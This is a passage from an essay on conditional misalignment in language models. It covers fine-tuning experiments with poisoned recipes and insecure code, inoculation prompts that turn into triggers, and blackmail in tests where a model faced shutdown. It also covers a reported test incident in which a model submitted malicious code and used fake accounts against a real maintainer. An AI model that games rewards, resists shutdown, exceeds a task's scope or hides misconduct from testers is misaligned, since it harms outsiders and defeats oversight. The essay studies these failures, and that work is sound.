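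They also tested the effect of format by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, without changing the content, and insecure code as advice to a user. They did the same with a set of statements of odd taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these statements also makes models misaligned, though it is hard to connect them with vice. Changing the format alone reduced the misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent. If the models had simply been learning that they were bad characters, the format should not have mattered so much.

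They also compared these models with models that had only been told to be evil. The fine-tuned models' evilness depended on distance from their training data, while the instructed models' did not. A full evil persona, equally bad on every subject, therefore seems to describe the instructed models better. The fine-tuned models had a trait between global and domain-specific, which weakened with distance from the setting where they had learned it.

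### Polite in conversation, bad at work

In the original experiments, the fine-tuning data included nothing to train the model to keep behaving well elsewhere. But companies train their models on a mixture of mostly harmless material. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a more realistic case in November 2025, in work that Dubiński and colleagues summarise. MacDiarmid's models had learned to "reward hack", or get a high score on a task by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Learning to do this also made them misaligned in other ways.

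The researchers then gave the models safety training that consisted of conversations. Afterwards the models behaved well in tests that resembled conversations, and someone who saw only those results would have thought the training had worked. But the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools such as a code editor to do a job, and on some tests as much as 70 percent of it remained.

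### The poisoned fish recipes

Dubiński's team set out to produce such a division in a case simple enough to show where it came from. They used a language model to write 3,000 poisonous recipes for fish or seafood and 3,000 safe recipes for other dishes, such as cheese and potato pierogi. A recipe for baked cod called for a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves, and one for anchovy pizza included a pinch of hemlock powder for a "flavor boost".

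The team used these recipes to make training sets in which 10, 20 or 30 percent of the examples were poisoned fish dishes and the rest were safe dishes without fish. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on these sets. Then they asked each model eight general questions in two versions, one ordinary and one that mentioned fish or the sea. For example, they asked how to make a quick buck, and also how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

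After training on the 20 percent mixture, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The rate was 4.3 percent for questions about making money in the maritime industry and 1.4 percent for questions about choosing guests for a seafood dinner party. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, when the questions did not mention the sea.

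Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the setting in which the model learned it. The model had learned one kind of harm in a fish-related setting and then did other kinds of harm there. It was not just repeating what it had learned about cod, because the fishing-trip question did not ask for a recipe. This pattern is closer to Neera Badhwar's limited unity, which holds only within a domain, than to Aristotle's version.

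The effect is small, though. Even on the fishing trip question, more than nine in ten answers were acceptable. The team sampled only 100 answers to each question, so the lower rates reflect only a handful of unacceptable answers. The team had also selected the three questions as illustrations.

GPT-4.1 showed less separation between the two settings. When poisoned recipes made up only 10 percent of its training data, it already gave misaligned answers to several of the ordinary questions, and it did so more often as that share rose. The same training can therefore confine bad behavior largely to one setting in one model but make another model behave somewhat worse everywhere.

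The recipes encouraged a division because all the harmful examples, and only those, involved fish. A model that behaved the same way throughout would have done poorly on either the harmful recipes or the safe ones, so the best fit to the whole training set was a model that behaved differently in the two settings. Dubiński and colleagues suggest more generally that a model can fit harmful examples partly by changing its overall tendencies and partly by learning tendencies tied to a context. Harmless examples counteract the overall change but may not affect the tendencies tied to a context.

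### Insecure code among harmless conversations

The team found a much larger effect when they returned to the insecure code. This time the harmful and harmless examples had almost nothing in common. The team mixed the code with ordinary requests for help and good answers, varying the share of insecure code from 0% to 100%, and trained at least three copies of each model on each mixture.

They then asked the eight general questions with and without an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a piece of text in the programming language Python. The instruction contained no harmful request, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when given it.

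| Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions (all mixtures up to 90% insecure code) | With the coding format, after training on 20% insecure code | With the coding format, after training on 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Mixing harmless conversations into training on insecure code almost eliminated GPT-4o's misalignment in normal conversation but only reduced it when prompts evoked coding. In the original experiment, which used no harmless examples, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, and 65 percent when prompts evoked coding. One part harmless conversation to nine parts insecure code was enough to make it look safe in normal conversation. In the coding format, however, it was nearly as bad after training on 20 percent insecure code as on 90 percent, and even 5 percent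 produced some misaligned answers.

The averages hide odd results on individual questions. On some, including one that offered to grant the model a single wish at any cost, misaligned answers in the coding format became less common as the share of insecure code increased. The team ruled out chance by training extra copies of the model, but has no full explanation. Other reminders of programming also had an effect, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, though the note had a weaker effect than a template.

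### Can later training remove the division?

A company that found this problem might try to fix it by training the model on more good examples. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. By the end, almost none of its answers to the ordinary questions were misaligned. In the coding format, 0.41 percent of answers were still misaligned, mostly those to two of the eight questions.

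They are right that the problem was not removed, but this result is far better than the 22 to 25 percent that GPT-4o showed when the same kinds of material were mixed together. A person who lapsed four times in a thousand would seem reformed. A company has less reason to be satisfied because, as Evans told Qureshi, if a billion people use a model every month, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of really misaligned behaviour will affect a lot of them. MacDiarmid's result is less encouraging, since much more of the misconduct survived in agentic tasks.

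Another remedy is the inoculation prompt, an instruction that developers add during training to permit or even request bad behaviour they expect in the training examples. The model should then be less likely to learn the behaviour as its normal way of acting, because it was doing what someone had asked. When the developers later remove the instruction, the behaviour should disappear too. MacDiarmid's team reported that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has begun using the method in its regular training.

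Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction could become a cue for bad behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" attached to every example. The model then behaved much better without any instruction, but became misaligned when told that it was a truth-seeking AI or a direct, honest assistant. These innocent instructions did not misalign the original model or one trained on secure code.

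They found something similar in models that had learned to answer personal questions as Hitler would have, for example by naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The models had learned to do this only when the user asked for answers in an unusual format. In that format, they gave Hitler's name as their own 31 percent of the time. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine out of ten copies almost never gave his name unless the instruction was present, when they nearly always did. Many also gave it when told never to adopt an unexpected character. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and only instructions very close to it brought back the Hitler persona.

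Even an honest reason for writing bad code could become a cue for misaligned answers. In 2025, models trained to write insecure code for teaching purposes had seemed safe. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4.1 on the same examples. When it was then told that its answers were for a class and would contain no intentional errors, an average of 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. The same treatment had little effect on GPT-4o.

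These experiments are probably harsher than a company's real training. Most of them used answers written by a different model. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6 to 11.6 percent. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell from 18.4 to 3.1 percent when the examples included written reasoning about why a wrong answer was wanted. Anthropic's training resembles these milder versions. But MacDiarmid's team also measured its success without the inoculation prompt, so the 75 to 90 percent figure doesn't measure how much misalignment the prompt would have triggered.

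A tester who does not know what was in the training data is unlikely to guess such cues. A safety test would not normally mention a fishing trip, for example.

### Does good conduct spread?

Good conduct can also be limited to the setting where a model learned it. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, which behaved well in conversation, sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. The model, which had access to a company's email, learned that an employee named Kyle was about to wipe it and was having an affair. In one case the model wrote that using the affair might be "an ethical gray area", but that being switched off would prevent it from serving American interests.

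Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model used no tools. They think that when the model had to act by itself, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Some of its good behaviour evidently depended on the Claude persona, although it still misbehaved at a high rate when the name was Claude.

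The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI passing up a chance to do wrong, in scenarios much like the tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Average misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. In a second set of examples, the AI also reasoned about its values and obligations as it passed up the chance. Training on these examples reduced misconduct to about 3 percent.

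Examples that looked quite unlike the tests worked even better. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The model had no tools, faced no threat of being switched off, and did not have to act itself. Training on these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1 percent, using roughly one twenty-eighth as much text as the scenario-based training needed for a similar result.

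In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, only slightly lower than with no special training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour works better than only showing it the behaviour. This fits Aristotle's view that acting well in unfamiliar cases takes practical wisdom. But the rewriting changed the advice in several ways at once, so the experiment does not prove that the reasons made the difference.

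The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories in which AIs behaved admirably, few of which had anything to do with blackmail. In the best version, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement lasted through later training. Listing some tools in the training conversations, without giving the model any reason to use them, also helped a little.

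Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. A good test result can therefore mean either that a model has improved generally or that it has learned how to behave in the test.

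All this evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models, and the team says it cannot rule out situations in which Claude would still do serious harm. A colleague, Lindsey (2026), was less hopeful in a later document, *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic group that studies what happens inside its models. Lindsey said that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then the group was spending much of its time investigating real misconduct, including an incident during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

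The two accounts are compatible. Good conduct spread widely to other settings after training on the advice conversations, but barely after training on 10,000 examples of the correct behaviour. A model's earlier training also matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing different statements of how they should behave. The models could still end up with different values after identical fine-tuning.

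### When the right behaviour spreads to the wrong place

Even good behaviour should not always spread from one setting to another. For example, a cattle breeder may reasonably choose animals by sex, but an employer may not choose staff that way. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on examples that were proper in their own setting, then asked them about a setting where the same behaviour would be wrong.

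They did this for three subjects, with 1,000 training examples for each. Some models learned to select animals by sex and then answered questions about equality between men and women. Others learned to preserve and share research data and then answered questions about app users' private data. A third set learned factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs, and then answered questions about human safety.

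Before training, the models gave misaligned answers to between 0.6 and 3.4 percent of the questions about equality. After training, they did so for between 29.2 and 51.1 percent. On privacy, the rate rose from at most 2.4 percent to between 11.9 and 31.2 percent. On physical safety, two of the models went from under 7 percent to 17 or 18 percent, while the other two started above 20 percent and got only slightly worse.

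Unlike the models trained on insecure code, these models did not become bad in general. No more than 2 percent of their answers to the questions Betley's team had used to detect emergent misalignment were misaligned. Bakman and colleagues also looked inside the models for a common direction of "evilness" and found that the changes behind the three kinds of misconduct had almost nothing in common. A model that recommended keeping users' private data had learned to recommend keeping data whether that was helpful or intrusive.

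The team deliberately worded the test questions like the training examples, which made confusion more likely. Rewording them reduced the misconduct on privacy but did not eliminate it. The team also found a milder form of the problem with examples from Dolly, an existing collection that developers use to train models. One example is a question about which vehicles to avoid if you do not want a flat tyre. After training on several hundred questions of this type, models were more likely to name groups of job applicants to avoid if you do not want an unreliable employee.

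Here the model separates settings too little. A difference in setting is sometimes a good reason to act differently, as MacIntyre's examples of the examiner and the lost property clerk showed. A model that carried every habit into every setting would be consistent, but a good model has to notice which differences matter. In a fine-tuned model, behavior may spread between settings because of similarities that have little to do with morality. Bakman's team found that the models represented the training and test questions in much the same way before fine-tuning, and that training then shifted both representations in a similar direction. When the team made the representations less alike during training, misconduct fell in most cases.

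Adding examples of safe answers on other subjects did not help much. For privacy, the team added up to 4,000 of them, four times the size of the original training set, and the misconduct remained high. As few as 50 examples of good answers about private data brought it back to its original level. The remedy therefore takes little data, provided that developers already know which setting the behaviour will spread to.

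## Is a divided AI system like a person who doubles?

Researchers deliberately produced the divisions in the fish-recipe and insecure-code models. The closest case outside such experiments came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack.

### An attack on a stranger's project

AISI gave Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, the model targeted a real, unrelated software project. It submitted a malicious change to the project's code and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick AI coding assistants into helping.

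The maintainer did not accept the change, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling Mythos 5's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

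In the reasoning it wrote out as it worked, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI was still unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If the model simply mistook a stranger for a character, this would be bad judgment rather than division.

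### Telling the model that the target was real

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the model periodically continues from a summary of its work so far. The AISI team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and replaced words like "personas" with neutral ones. They then inserted as many as sixteen clarifications, such as that the attack would affect real people, that the maintainer was outside the exercise, and that the attack would not lead to the flag. From there they either let the model continue the task or asked it about the maintainer.

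With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all sixteen, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in each of 25 runs. It stopped in most runs only when the team added a separate section ordering it not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25.

Three other Claude models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said a real person would be harmed. But when the team asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

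### Which human account fits?

In Lifton's account of disavowal, an SS doctor knew that the people he selected would die but did not interpret this as murder. Mythos 5 also had the relevant knowledge without acting on it. In a larger set of simulated scenarios, it mentioned real-world harm in its reasoning in only 40 percent of the runs in which it attacked, so it apparently never raised the question in the rest. The likeness to disavowal is weaker where Mythos 5 did give reasons, because it often denied the facts by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, whereas the doctor accepted the facts and changed their meaning.

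Its grounds for this claim were poor. Most often it pointed out that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Sometimes it cited the computer's clock, which showed 2026, the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues collected fifteen kinds of invalid justification from the models' answers, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had selected for models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, though they had no access to its details.

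These justifications look a lot like Bandura's moral disengagement. For the Auschwitz doctors, there was little evidence that excuses made the killing possible. The AISI team could partly test this with Mythos 5, because some of their clarifications removed details that the model had used as excuses. The model attacked just as often, so those excuses probably didn't make the attack possible, though it may have found others.

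The view that perpetrators excluded their victims from morality fits the original run quite well, since nobody owes anything to a character in a game. It fits the replays badly, because there Mythos 5 answered that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. A Nazi who believed that he owed Jews nothing had no reason to give such an answer when asked.

Waller's unitary-self account, in which taking part changes a person's only self, fits one finding well. In the 25 runs with all sixteen clarifications, the team asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every step. As the attack went on, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with its task. Nothing it had learned justified the change. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had found out, and judged it to be evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in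 18 runs and evidence for a link in one run.

In a language model, such a change might have a simpler cause than the one Waller proposed for people. The model predicts what comes next from text that includes its own earlier steps, so after a long record of attacking someone, a claim that the target is fair game becomes a more natural continuation. This explanation is speculative. The change in Mythos 5 also lasted only as long as the run, which left the model's weights unchanged, whereas Waller's perpetrators stayed changed.

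The institutional account also explains a good deal. AISI had given the models internet access, switched off some of their safeguards and told them not to give up if their first approach failed. It had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, and AISI said this pushed the models towards transgression, according to Cyber Daily. MacIntyre described roles in which considerations from outside the role carry no weight. In the replays, a direct order greatly changed Mythos 5's conduct, but facts about who would be hurt had no effect. This contrast is imperfect because the sixteen clarifications already included one that the maintainer was off limits.

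But models in the same situation behaved very differently from one another, as the men of Battalion 101 did, so the situation cannot be the whole explanation. The institutional account and Waller's still explain more of these findings than doubling does, because none of the findings requires a second self.

### No guilt, no home and often no memory

Lifton thought doubling protected a doctor from guilt and let him go on seeing himself as humane. Nobody has shown that a language model feels guilt, so a second self may have nothing to protect it from. Mythos 5 also has no family to reassure it that it is good. A tendency to finish tasks regardless of the consequences would explain its one-sided reasoning, even if it had no need for self-respect.

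A doctor on leave remembered what he had done in the camp and had to find a way to live with it. A model often has no memory of its other conversations. In the replays, one copy of Mythos 5 answered the question about harm and another carried on with the attack. Both started from the same notes, but neither saw what the other wrote. It is as if Sereny could have questioned Stangl one morning at Treblinka, then turned back the clock and let him spend the same morning without the interview. Stangl needed building projects and brandy to maintain such a separation, but the model kept its answer and the attack apart without effort.

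The division in an AI system can also follow trivial cues. In the research on conditional misalignment, an instruction to write the answer as a piece of Python text was enough to bring out bad behaviour, such as praising Nazis. A doctor arriving at Auschwitz, by contrast, entered a place where almost everything was different, including what his colleagues expected of him. A change in writing format alone does not normally have this effect on people.

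### Characters learned from people

The likeness may be more than verbal. Language models learn to imitate human writing, including that of people who do wrong at work and make excuses for it. When a model gives excuses like a perpetrator's, it may have learned the pattern from people who used it to avoid guilt. The model's excuses and the perpetrators' would then have a common origin, even if the model has no guilt to avoid.

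Lifton also insisted that the second self was a functioning whole. A persona fits this description better than a single bad habit does, because it has its own standards, manner and reasons. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that their models had learned "conditional personas" and could show a completely different character depending on seemingly insignificant cues in the prompt. Similarly, in Anthropic's blackmail tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

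By this standard, the model trained on poisoned fish recipes is a better candidate for doubling than Mythos 5, because the setting brought out several kinds of misconduct. Mythos 5's fake accounts and malicious code were all means of completing the exercise. If it had a second character, we would expect that character to show in matters unrelated to the flag.

Even the fish-recipe model is not a very good example of doubling. It usually behaved well even when a user mentioned fishing, and Li and Dai's team found that misconduct in such models tends to fade gradually. This looks more like one character with uneven habits than two separate characters. The idea of personas may explain where a model's excuses come from, but the excuses do not seem to serve the same purpose for the model as they did for the doctors.

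### Divided knowledge

A model's knowledge can also be divided. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, use "compartmentalization" to mean a model's failure to recognise that two presentations, such as an English text and a Swahili one, contain the same information. In the worst case, the model learns all of that information twice, once from each presentation.

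Howe and Wingate produced this failure by training models on English text in up to eight separate codes. Each word had a different number in each code, with nothing to mark those numbers as the same word. With eight codes, one small model needed five times as many training steps to predict text as well as a model trained on a single code. The researchers then added examples of the same passage in two codes. The models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly, but in most cases they still failed to combine what they had learned in the different codes. Howe and Wingate also cite a related problem in the largest commercial models. Calderon and colleagues found that these models could recite many facts in the style of an encyclopedia but could not give them in answer to a question.

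Mythos 5 might have had a similar problem in reverse. Perhaps it could say, when asked, that the maintainer was real, but didn't think of this while it worked. If so, it was ignorant when it acted, like MacIntyre's railwayman, and its values were not divided. This could explain some of the runs in which its reasoning never mentioned harm.

It does not explain all of them. In one run, Mythos 5 noted that a real user was active in a discussion it was about to interfere with, and its reasoning included the word "careful". The model had the relevant knowledge when it made its decision, but dismissed it by deciding that the setup was "presumably staged".

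Combining a divided model's knowledge would not necessarily make it behave consistently. Howe and Wingate measured how well their models predicted text, which has little to do with how a model treats people. Stangl knew the same things about children at home and at the camp, but he acted on them only at home.

### A split character or a mistaken one?

By contrast, in some earlier test incidents that Anthropic investigated separately, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model with a single, well-meaning character could do harm in that situation just by believing its instructions. If such a false belief is the only problem, correcting it should stop the harm.

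Mythos 5 continued after the mistake was corrected, which is strong evidence against an innocent misreading. But its answers drifted back towards "simulated" as it worked, so it may have been mistaken again by the time it did the most damage. To settle this, researchers would have to look for steps where a model writes in its reasoning that the target is real and then attacks anyway.

They could also interrupt the exercise to ask for advice about an unrelated moral dilemma. If the model has a second character, the advice should be noticeably worse than usual, but if it has a single character that is wrong about its target, the advice should be as good as usual.

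Another test would be to let the same copy continue after it has answered the question about harm. If answering makes it stop, it resembles a person who had never asked himself whether he was doing wrong. If it answers that a real person will be hurt and then carries on, its conduct conflicts with the standards it states. Even this would not prove that it holds those standards. A model may give the acceptable answer because that is how assistants answer such questions, much as an elderly doctor might have done when Lifton interviewed him.

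Good conduct in ordinary tests cannot show whether an AI system is divided, because a good character and a divided one may behave identically there. In its own behaviour tests, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in which the models could attack outsiders unconnected to the task.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
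|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

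The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of 200 runs the model reached the limit on how much text it could process. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning included the correct statement that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

GPT-5.5 has a perfect score, but it held back mainly because of practical obstacles, so it might well go further where an attack is easier. Opus 5.5 had the same result but gave better reasons for holding back. However, the newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. The newer models may have better values, or they may only be better at noticing tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's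 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discounting a model's misbehavior in a test, even if the model had stated that nothing was real. They note that OpenAI found signs of the same belief in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, where its models were doing real work.
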